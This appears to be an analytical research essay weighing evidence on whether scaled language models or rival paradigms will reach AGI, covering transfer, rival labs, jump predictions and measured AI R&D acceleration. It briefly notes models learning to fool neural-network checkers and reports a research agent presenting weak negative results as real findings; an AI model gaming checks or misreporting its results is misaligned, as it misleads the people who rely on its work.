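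Both theses concern amounts of compute that people could actually assemble, so a shortage of compute counts against them if AGI would need more than that. If investors merely lose interest in 2028, the theses remain untested. But if each further gain still takes ten times as much compute as the last, and AGI is six such gains away, it would need a million times as much compute as labs have now. No one could pay for that, so the narrow thesis, that scaled language models can reach AGI, would be false in practice even though models had kept improving with more compute.

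A stall may be clear evidence of technical limits only if it happens in the next few years. If spending growth slows sharply around 2030, as the commenter on *A Bear Case* expected, later plateaus will nearly always have an economic explanation as well as a technical one.

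## Do trained skills carry over to tasks that cannot be checked?

Trained skills carry over to tasks that no program can check, but models improve much less on those tasks than on the ones developers train directly. This matters a great deal to the narrow thesis, because reinforcement learning has brought its largest gains on tasks with checkable answers, and much of the work an AGI would have to do lacks such answers.

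### Transfer and coverage

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that an automatic check is dependable because a program runs it, whereas a model can learn to fool a neural network that checks its work.

Open-ended work has no such check. No program can decide whether a research direction is promising, and a diplomat may wait years to find out whether a treaty was good. Many tasks fall in between. A company's profit is an exact number, but it arrives once a year and depends partly on luck.

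The recipe could still reach AGI in two ways. Skills that a model learns on checkable tasks could carry over to the rest (transfer), or developers could turn every valuable task into training data (coverage).

Training a model on every kind of task may be enough, even if skills transfer little between tasks. Suppose cognitive work consists of 20,000 kinds of task, and each needs 100 practice environments at $1,000 apiece. The environments would cost $2 billion, about what Google is reportedly paying for Mechanize, a company that builds them. A model has to learn each task only once, because every copy then has the skill. This approach counts as scaling, since even the strict reading of the narrow thesis allows the number of practice tasks to grow.

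The price could be far too low for tasks that last a year, and new kinds of work keep appearing. Covering tasks that cannot be checked also requires a substitute for the check, usually a reward model, which is a second network that learns from human judgements to score answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) applies this idea to prose, trying to learn a reward that recognizes expert writing. Without a reliable reward, models tend to produce text that is fluent but poor.

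### Sutskever's claim

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that models generalize dramatically worse than people, as a possible explanation for why models did so well on tests but had so little effect on the economy. He compared them to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Sutskever thought that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do.

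A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as much. The comparison favors the child a little, because the models' text covers law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, which is more than any child learns, and because evolution prepared the child's brain before it heard a word.

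Needing a lot of data is a different problem from generalizing badly, although the two often occur together. A model that needs a lot of data can still become excellent at tasks where data is plentiful, so the inefficiency mainly makes covering those tasks more expensive. It is a much worse problem for jobs with few examples, such as negotiating a peace treaty.

Sutskever's claim also leaves open whether the fault lies in language modeling or in training large networks by gradient descent, because every model he had in mind involved both.

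### Training on mathematics and testing on conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how far the effects of one kind of training spread. They gave several copies of a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the same amount of reinforcement learning. The copies differed only in their 5,000 practice prompts and in whether a checker or a reward model scored their answers. The researchers measured conversational skill by how often an AI judge preferred the model's reply to a reference reply, after adjusting for length.

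| Practice prompts | Who scores the answers | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Competition mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Competition mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Practice at mathematics improved programming by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It improved conversation too. A simple measure of transfer is

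transfer = gain from training on something else ÷ gain from training on the task itself

For conversation, this ratio is (29.9 − 4.3) ÷ (61.2 − 4.3), or 0.45, so training on mathematics improved the model nearly half as much as direct practice did.

Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. An earlier model trained on 46 times as many scored 30.3 on conversation. But adding chat prompts kept raising the score, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000. Chat training also improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though it used no reference answers.

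These results are more encouraging for coverage than for transfer. They come from small models that answered without reasoning at length, and holding a pleasant conversation is much easier than running a laboratory. Some of the improvement in conversation may also come from getting an untrained model to use what it already knew. The ranking seems solid, because a second AI judge gave lower scores to all three models it rated but still put chat practice well ahead.

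The experiment also gives a fairer measure of data efficiency than the comparison with childhood, because the model already knew some mathematics. Each run took about 61,000 attempts (60 rounds of 1,024) to raise the mathematics score by eight points, which is probably far more practice than a student would need for a similar improvement.

Transfer also occurs in large models. Because of this, Beren Millidge doubted, in the September discussion with Patel, that models would excel only at what people had trained them to do.

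### The "growing chasm"

AI research includes both tasks that can be checked and tasks that cannot, and AI systems perform very differently on the two. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks".

Their main evidence is an experiment from a paper all three co-wrote, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were still unpublished, so it couldn't look up the answers. For each question, it had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

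The agent did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those of the human authors. But it tested its hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. It abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agent responded by adding caveats. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions with different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

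Newer models have the same difficulty. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each, and none of the 135 submissions met the full standard. GPT-6 Astra did pass every scientific integrity check on 11 problems, compared with 6 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

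This is good evidence that the gap exists but weaker evidence that it is growing, because a single round of grading can't show a trend. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. The gap can also grow while models improve on both checkable and uncheckable tasks. The tasks differ in difficulty too, since most people couldn't produce a publishable paper on an unfamiliar question in six days either. To find out how much of the failure comes from the task being uncheckable, the testers could give skilled researchers the same question, time and budget, then compare the researchers' advantage over the agent with their advantage on checkable tasks of the same length.

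### Easy questions that models still get wrong

If skills transfer poorly, models should also fail at simple tasks that nobody thought to train them on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such tasks, built at Google. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

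The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Every original had to be easy to explain, easy for ordinary people and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. At least one of five models from earlier in 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Faisal reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026) that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small error rates compound quickly, so a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row only 61% of the time.

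The low consistency scores are weak evidence that the models lack the skills. The top five models got at least one right answer in four tries in every family, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. The choice of questions also exaggerates the weakness, because they are ones that models had already failed, not a random sample of easy ones.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failures on a different visual test: 53% came from errors in perception, 41% from wrong inferences about things not directly visible, and only 5% from errors in abstract reasoning. These models seem to reason well about pictures they have misread. That is a narrower problem than Sutskever's, and more training on images might fix it.

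In the second test, models that failed the same task also tended to fail it for the same reason (a median of 80% of them did, on tasks that at least five models got wrong). Something the models share must be responsible, but they share both the language-model recipe and deep learning, so this result doesn't show which one is.

### Patel and Greenblatt on skills that developers can't train

Patel and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, debated transfer and coverage in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Patel thinks models became good at programming largely because companies spent billions of dollars turning expert judgement into demonstrations and practice environments. He doubts that a model could run a chip factory or get a bill through Congress without equivalent data. He says even a brilliant graduate wouldn't know what to do if put in charge of negotiating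 with Iran.

Greenblatt replied that a capable generalist with time to prepare would do pretty well, because most fields are fairly shallow. Developers could train a model in a huge variety of environments where it has to work out what is going on and adapt. The model would then learn the chip factory's methods on the job, as a new engineer does. If this works, the ability to learn quickly has to transfer, and knowledge of the particular job matters less.

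Greenblatt also thinks transfer is already common, because models are useful even though their training environments look quite different from real use. It is hard to name a field without checkable answers where models haven't improved a great deal since GPT-4. A model can learn as much about an unfamiliar codebase in an hour as a person would in a few weeks, though it can't match someone who has worked on the code for two years.

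Greenblatt and Patel disagreed about how much of the progress comes from expert data. Greenblatt estimated that leading labs spend 10 to 20 times as much on computation as on data, and thought that losing the last two doublings of expert data would make little difference. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He is right that a small share of spending doesn't prove that something is unimportant. Greenblatt suggested a more informative experiment, in which one team would train a model with today's methods and very little expert data, and another would use 2024 methods and a great deal of it. If the first model did better even on tasks that neither model had been trained on, that would be evidence for transfer. If the second did better, that would mean progress has depended more on coverage.

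Patel's best objection is that developers can't put a year of running a business into a practice environment, so they might not find out whether a new model has the skill until it has failed at the job. Greenblatt proposed testing models on strange tasks that last a few days and extrapolating from the results. These tests would catch a general failure to transfer, but not one that appears only after months.

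Greenblatt's last reply was that complete transfer may not be needed, because AI that was superb at designing chips, robots and other AI could transform the world even if it was hopeless at politics. This is plausible, but an AI with no skill at politics isn't AGI under the definitions used here. If it went on to invent a better kind of AI, the result might favour either thesis. Greenblatt has at least made a checkable prediction that once AI can do all AI research, it will probably beat people at every job within about a year.

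### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of a skill that no one could train directly. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Finding the theory requires new concepts, but a program could check part of the result. General relativity predicts that the closest point of a planet's orbit to the Sun moves forward on each orbit by

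angle = 6πGM ÷ (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its longest diameter) and e its departure from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds per century, which matches a discrepancy that astronomers had measured but not explained before 1911. One match isn't enough, because a model could get it by tampering with Newton's law. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall did so by changing the exponent in the inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. The model should also predict that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, which nobody measured until 1919. Einstein's own calculation in 1911 gave only half of that.

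A pass would be strong evidence for the narrow thesis. A model trained on the writing of 1911 is a language model by the competence rule, and it would have done what sceptics such as Steven Byrnes say language models can't. If the chance of a pass by the end of 2030 is 30% under the narrow thesis and 6% under broad-only, a pass favours the narrow thesis by 5 to 1, or 7 decibans. A sceptic might still object that the geometry Einstein needed was already in print, so the model only combined known ideas. Sceptics should therefore say before the test whether they would accept a pass.

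Failure would be much weaker evidence. On the same figures, it would favour broad-only by a ratio of 0.94/0.70, or 1.3 decibans. Nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed too, so AGI as most people define it doesn't require passing this test. Far less text also survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and a network that needs so much data to learn might fail for that reason alone.

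Leaks of later knowledge are the main reason a pass might not be valid. A scanned book may have a modern introduction, and the people who write the practice problems for reinforcement learning would know how physics turned out. The testers would know too, and could give the idea away by asking whether gravity might be a matter of geometry. Using several discoveries with different cut-off dates, including some obscure ones, would help.

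### Testing other kinds of network

Weak transfer in language models counts against the narrow thesis. Researchers would have to give other kinds of network the same test to find out whether the broad thesis is also less likely to be true.

The tasks can't depend on language, because rivals trained without it would fail for that reason alone. This rules out the 1911 test for a network trained only on video. Unfamiliar games are more suitable. The games in ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, come without instructions, and scores depend partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people. Researchers could train a language model and a rival on one set of games until they played equally well, then count the actions each needs to learn a new set. They should also report how much computation and earlier data each network had used, because broader training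 before the test is itself an advantage.

This example starts with the same invented probabilities as before. It assumes that the probability of language models still showing weak transfer after much more scaling is 0.15 under the narrow thesis, 0.45 under broad-only and 0.6 under new ideas. If language models do show weak transfer, the assumed probability that the rivals also do badly is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively.

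| What researchers find | Narrow | Broad-only | New ideas | Broad thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Language models transfer weakly | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The rivals transfer weakly too | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A rival transfers well | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The result for language models favours broad-only over the narrow thesis by a ratio of 3, or nearly 5 decibans. With these inputs, the result for the rivals doesn't change the probability of the narrow thesis, but it moves that of the broad thesis to either 0.50 or 0.92. Someone who knows only that language models generalize badly therefore has good reason to doubt the narrow thesis and much less reason to doubt the broad one.

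Strong transfer would be about as informative, provided that outsiders knew what the developers had trained the model to do. Suppose a language model that had practised only checkable tasks became an excellent research supervisor. That result might have a probability of 0.5 under the narrow thesis and 0.15 under broad-only, which is 5 decibans for the narrow thesis. If the lab had quietly hired a thousand supervisors to grade the model's answers, the same performance would be evidence of coverage rather than transfer. It would still support the narrow thesis, but it would give little reason to expect the model to do well at a job nobody had prepared it for.

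## What would a rival to language models have to show?

A rival would have to do well at many kinds of tasks without having learned its skills from human text. If such a system beat the best language models, or improved faster than they did as its developers added computing power, that would be strong evidence for the broad-only hypothesis. Several companies have raised large sums to build one. As of early December 2026, none has publicly shown a system that competes with language models across a wide range of intellectual work.

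### How AlphaZero learned without human games

The precedent for much of this work is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability P(a) for each legal move a, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network starts with random weights, so its output is useless at first.

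To choose a move, the program explores possible continuations. At each position it reaches, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average estimated result of the continuations it has tried after that move, n(a) is the number of times it has tried the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. During training, the program explores about 800 continuations before each move. Once the game ends with result z, gradient descent lowers

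loss = (z − v)² − sum of π(a) × log P(a) over all moves a

where π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. The full formula also has a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search finds that it works and devotes 60% of its visits to that move. Training then raises the network's probability towards 60%. The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives the sacrifice a higher probability from the start, so the search can look further ahead. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

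Chess suited this method unusually well because the rules gave the program a perfect simulator and every game ended with an undisputed result. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned its own model of each game instead of using the rules during its search, but it still had to play an enormous number of games that a program could score. Nobody can run a hospital millions of times to see which policies work. As Transformer points out, the tricks AlphaZero learned for chess wouldn't help it fold a protein, although the same learning method might.

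### What the rival companies are building

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build a system that learns from experience and play without imitating human data. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply the chips for its reinforcement learning "superlearners". It has no product and probably won't have one for quite some time.

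Three of the six "cofounders" who joined by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which began by imitating human StarCraft II games. The game is hard to learn without human examples because it allows so many actions that a player starting at random may almost never do anything worth rewarding.

Ineffable also has to find a way to learn from much less experience. Waymo's self-driving cars have travelled over 200 million miles, while the Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving test. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total is about 6.7 million hours, more than 130,000 times as much. Many of those miles were ordinary taxi service and may not have been necessary for training, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

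LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models, which predict how a situation will change, often in response to an action. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July LeCun again called language models a dead end. AMI Labs' approach extends the design behind V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, to causes and effects of every kind. A manager with a goal such as "launch in a new market" divides it into steps and then smaller steps. Supporters of world models think language models do this unreliably because they predict the results of each step badly.

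Researchers disagree about whether language models lack world models. In 2022, one group trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. Researchers later trained transformers to give almost flawless driving directions for New York, but the map recovered from these models was full of impossible routes. Learning to predict text can therefore produce a world model, but that world model may be inaccurate even when the predictions are good.

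AMI's published results are still preliminary. Tech Times reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the JEPA training target but showed that current models remained brittle. In September, AMI's Michael Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story. Other world-model companies, such as Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, which raised $1 billion in 2026, and Odyssey, which raised $310 million, mostly generate explorable scenes. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to a language model from 2019.

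Two newer companies are working on how networks learn. Sutton's Oak Lab wants agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Jerry Tworek's Core Automation is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Core Automation also plans to automate as much of its own research as it can.

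| Company | Main source of the system's skill | What success would support |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Trial and error without human data | Broad-only hypothesis |
| AMI Labs | Video and other sensory data | Broad-only, unless most of the video counts as human-produced media |
| Oak Lab | Its own continuing experience | Broad-only if it uses known methods, otherwise new ideas |
| Core Automation | Depends on the algorithm it develops | Any of the three hypotheses |

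Core Automation is the hardest to classify because its plans are so broad. A better architecture that still learned from human text would fit the narrow thesis, while a learning algorithm not based on known methods would support the new-ideas hypothesis.

### What the founding of these companies shows

The departures show that some very good researchers think another approach is worth trying, but that would be true under any of the three hypotheses. Thousands of people work on AI, so a few dozen would leave to try something else even if language models were certain to reach AGI. Researchers who are content with the current recipe mostly stay where they are, and the news doesn't report that. If someone gave a wave of such companies a probability of 0.90 under the narrow thesis and 0.95 under broad-only, seeing one would provide about a quarter of a deciban of evidence for broad-only.

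Founders also leave for reasons that have little to do with whether language models will work. Tworek said the kind of fundamental research he wanted to do was no longer possible at OpenAI. When Silver launched Ineffable, he wrote that "other forms of AI will succeed in my absence" and named generative language among them.

The money is weak evidence too, because investors will pay for a small chance of an enormous return. If an AGI company would be worth $5 trillion, buying into Ineffable at $5 billion breaks even when its chance of success is 0.1%. Even if dilution from later funding rounds and the wait for a return raise the required chance tenfold, it is still only 1%. Fashion also affects funding. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

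For similar reasons, a lack of results so far is weak evidence against these companies. Most are less than two years old, and they have much less computing power than the leading labs. It would be stronger evidence if Ineffable still had no results after training with as much compute as a leading language model.

### What would count as a diagnostic success

AlphaZero plays chess far better than a language model does, but few people think this shows that language models can't reach AGI. Case and Danger's cheap symbolic solver for abstract reasoning puzzles is a similar example. Nearly everyone who accepts the narrow thesis expects specialised programs to beat general ones at some tasks, so a win on one kind of task is about equally likely under all three hypotheses.

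To tell the two theses apart, a rival would have to succeed at many kinds of task. Outside testers could choose several dozen tasks that the developers hadn't seen, such as playing unfamiliar games, designing mechanisms in a physics simulator, running a simulated company and finding the laws behind a set of measurements. The rival would have to beat the best language models on most of them. On the figures used earlier, even matching the language models would provide nearly 8 decibans of evidence for broad-only over the narrow thesis.

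Language makes such a test awkward, because most intellectual work involves reading and writing. A system that has never seen text can't review a contract, however intelligent it is. Its developers could teach it language late in training, using about as many words as a child hears. If it could then do office work, nearly all of its competence would have to come from something other than that text, since a language model trained on so little text would be very weak. The testers should also record what the system could do before it was taught language.

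In mathematics, a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, as the rules of chess determine who has won. A network could start from random weights, generate its own problems and learn to prove theorems. But the checker's libraries contain definitions and theorems that people worked out over centuries, so the network would still be using human knowledge. Even without the libraries, its success would cover only one subject.

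A rival could also be diagnostic before it overtakes language models, if it improves more steeply with compute. Suppose the best language models get 10% of a varied set of tasks wrong, and every tenfold increase in training compute removes a fifth of the errors. A rival gets 40% wrong at the same starting compute, but each tenfold increase halves its errors. After n increases, the error rates are

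language model: 10% × 0.8ⁿ

rival: 40% × 0.5ⁿ

After two increases, the rival is still behind, with an error rate of 10% against the language model's 6.4%. After three, both are at about 5%, and then the rival leads. An observer who compared only today's scores would have dismissed the rival.

The comparison has to include all the computation. A reinforcement learning system may use most of its compute to simulate practice attempts, and leaving that out would make it look more efficient than it is. The testers also need measurements over a wide range of sizes, because a steep early curve may flatten and a method that looks good in a small model may disappoint in a large one, as MiniMax found with its hybrid attention. If a steeper curve over, for example, a thousandfold range of compute has a probability of 0.45 under broad-only and 0.15 under the narrow thesis, observing it would favour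 broad-only by nearly 5 decibans. It would not prove that language models can't reach AGI, since a method that improves more slowly can still get there.

### Rivals with a language model inside

Any rival that wants customers will be under pressure to include a language model, because people want to give instructions in words. Meta's researchers have already connected V-JEPA 2 to one. If such a system did what language models alone can't, supporters of both theses could attribute its success to their own approach.

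Testers could measure how much each part of a hybrid contributes by testing the parts separately and together. Suppose a hybrid of a language model and a world model scores 80 on a broad set of tasks, while the language model alone scores 40 and the world model alone scores 10. The language model then contributes 40 points by itself and 70 when added to the world model. The world model contributes 10 by itself and 40 when added to the language model. On average, the language model accounts for 55 of the 80 points and the world model for 25, so the hybrid would count as a language model under the competence rule.

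That verdict could be misleading. The narrow thesis is about how far scaling can go, so it also matters whether larger language models could have reached 80 without the world model. If they score 40, 55 and 70 as they grow, the world model was a shortcut to a score that scaling would have reached. If they score 40, 42 and 43, the world model supplied something that scaling doesn't, and the hybrid is evidence for broad-only even though most of its points come from the language model.

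Human text can also influence a rival in less visible ways. Using a language model to write the simulator's code is fairly harmless, since the rival still has to learn how to succeed in the simulator. But if a language model scores each attempt, human text shapes what the rival learns through those scores. Developers who want to show that their system learned without human text would have to publish where its rewards came from.

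### Alexander's argument that progress would hardly pause

Scott Alexander doubts that the need for a new paradigm would delay AGI much. His rule of thumb, applied earlier, gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within about five. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he predicts "a few months of confusion" once extra compute stops improving language models, while the labs try out proposals they already have. He expects progress then to resume from where language models stopped, "going at the same rate".

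Alexander's waiting times depend heavily on how large the missing idea is. Under his rule, the wait for a 25% chance of an advance is a third of the time since the last comparable one. His list of landmarks includes the training that turned language models into chatbots, in 2022, and neural networks, in the 1950s. An advance comparable to the chatbot training would have a 25% chance of arriving within 16 months, and one comparable to neural networks would have the same chance within about 23 years. The argument is therefore strongest against people like LeCun, who expect a different kind of deep learning. It is weaker against someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as fundamental as the neural network, though Alexander considers this unlikely because the brain is a neural network too.

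He also expects the actual wait to be shorter than the rule suggests. Easy discoveries come first, which should slow a field down, but the number of researchers usually grows enough to compensate. In AI that number has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to it.

The quick switch is harder to defend than the waiting times. The labs already have the computers, but they may have to wait for the data a promising method needs. According to Transformer, world models would need much more data to improve as much as language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the best data, first-person video of everyday tasks, is so scarce that start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. If Cameron is right that world models are at the level of GPT-2, a few months is very optimistic for the switch. A method that learns in simulation could improve faster because it generates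 its own data.

The claim about the rate of progress can be checked against a recent change. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of task models could complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, when reinforcement learning was becoming a major source of improvement. Progress resumed from where pretraining had left it, as Alexander's argument would suggest, but roughly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. The change was also easy, because the labs could add reinforcement learning to existing language models without starting again.

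A new paradigm should generally bring faster progress. If a lab switches only when the new method overtakes the old one, its best model never gets worse, and the new method must be improving faster at that moment to overtake the old one. A chart of the best models' performance would then bend upwards at the switch, without a plateau. Performance would plateau only if language models stopped improving before a replacement was ready.

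Even that gap might be hard to see. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a three-month pause would leave models at a little over half of the expected horizon. METR's uncertainty about a single model can be much larger than that, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. A year's pause would leave models at a tenth of the expected horizon, which would be easy to see.

If Alexander is even roughly right, smooth progress in AI as a whole barely helps distinguish the two theses. Suppose the chance of a visible pause before AGI is 10% if the narrow thesis is true and 15% if only the broad thesis is true, because labs would usually replace language models in time. A smooth record then has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, which gives a quarter of a deciban of evidence for the narrow thesis. To learn more, an observer would have to track language models separately from whatever replaces them. The leading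 labs' secrecy would make it hard to know which group a new model belongs in.

### Byrnes's prediction of a sharp jump

Steven Byrnes expects nearly the opposite, that brain-like AGI will look irrelevant until shortly before it surpasses people at everything. He guesses that once it does anything impressive that language models can't, superintelligence will need at most 30 more person-years of research and will follow within two years, possibly within the same training run. He also expects training to take about a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022.

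His reason is that, unlike language models, a system that doesn't imitate people has to build its abilities from scratch. Anything that could stop it short of superintelligence would probably have stopped it before it became useful. He compares this to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, went from roughly the strength of the thousandth-best human Go player to better than the best in about 25 hours of training.

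Those 25 hours cover one training run of a mature program and leave out the years of research that produced it. Computers took decades to go from playing weak amateur chess to beating the world champion. One critic of Byrnes therefore expects early versions of any new paradigm to be inefficient, so someone with a huge data centre would get useful but imperfect results well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers would probably also combine the early versions with language models or human data, which would make the transition more gradual. Byrnes answered that imitation would hinder a brain-like learner, much as a person would learn badly if they automatically repeated whatever they heard.

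Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps, the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Even so, engineers may not see gradual progress. Steam engines developed gradually, but someone who copies a steam engine part by part has a machine that does nothing until the last part is in place.

The jump Byrnes describes would be very strong evidence. Suppose its probability by the end of 2032 is 0.005 under the narrow thesis, 0.02 under broad-only and 0.15 under new ideas. A jump would favour the new-ideas hypothesis over the narrow thesis by 30 to 1, or about 15 decibans. If none occurs by then, that would favour the narrow thesis by only 0.7 decibans. Byrnes predicts that little will be visible beforehand, so today's smooth trends aren't evidence against his view either.

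A sudden acceleration alone would not confirm Byrnes's view, because language models that speed up AI research could produce one too. The difference would be in how the new system learns and how little compute it needs. A small group with ordinary hardware should be able to produce the jump Byrnes describes, whereas a jump from automated research would most likely start in the labs with the best language models.

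### How much AI research have language models automated?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

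OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which measures how well its agents do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Research tasks, by estimated human time | Completed without help in March | In October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

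The October rate for the longer tasks was well above the March rate for the shorter ones. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of the agents a day.

Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in its code output in the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR has examined how much faster research that would imply. If researchers spend a share s of their time on coding, AI makes coding k times as fast, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, then

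research speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If s is one half, the speed-up can't exceed 2 however fast coding becomes, and code output can't more than double. An eightfold increase in code output means at least one assumption is wrong. Either coding took up at least seven eighths of the work, or engineers now write much more code for each useful result. The second explanation seems more likely, since faster coding lets people test ideas that wouldn't have been worth the effort before.

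METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's contribution, progress would therefore have been roughly 1.2 times as fast as before.

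The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

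Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

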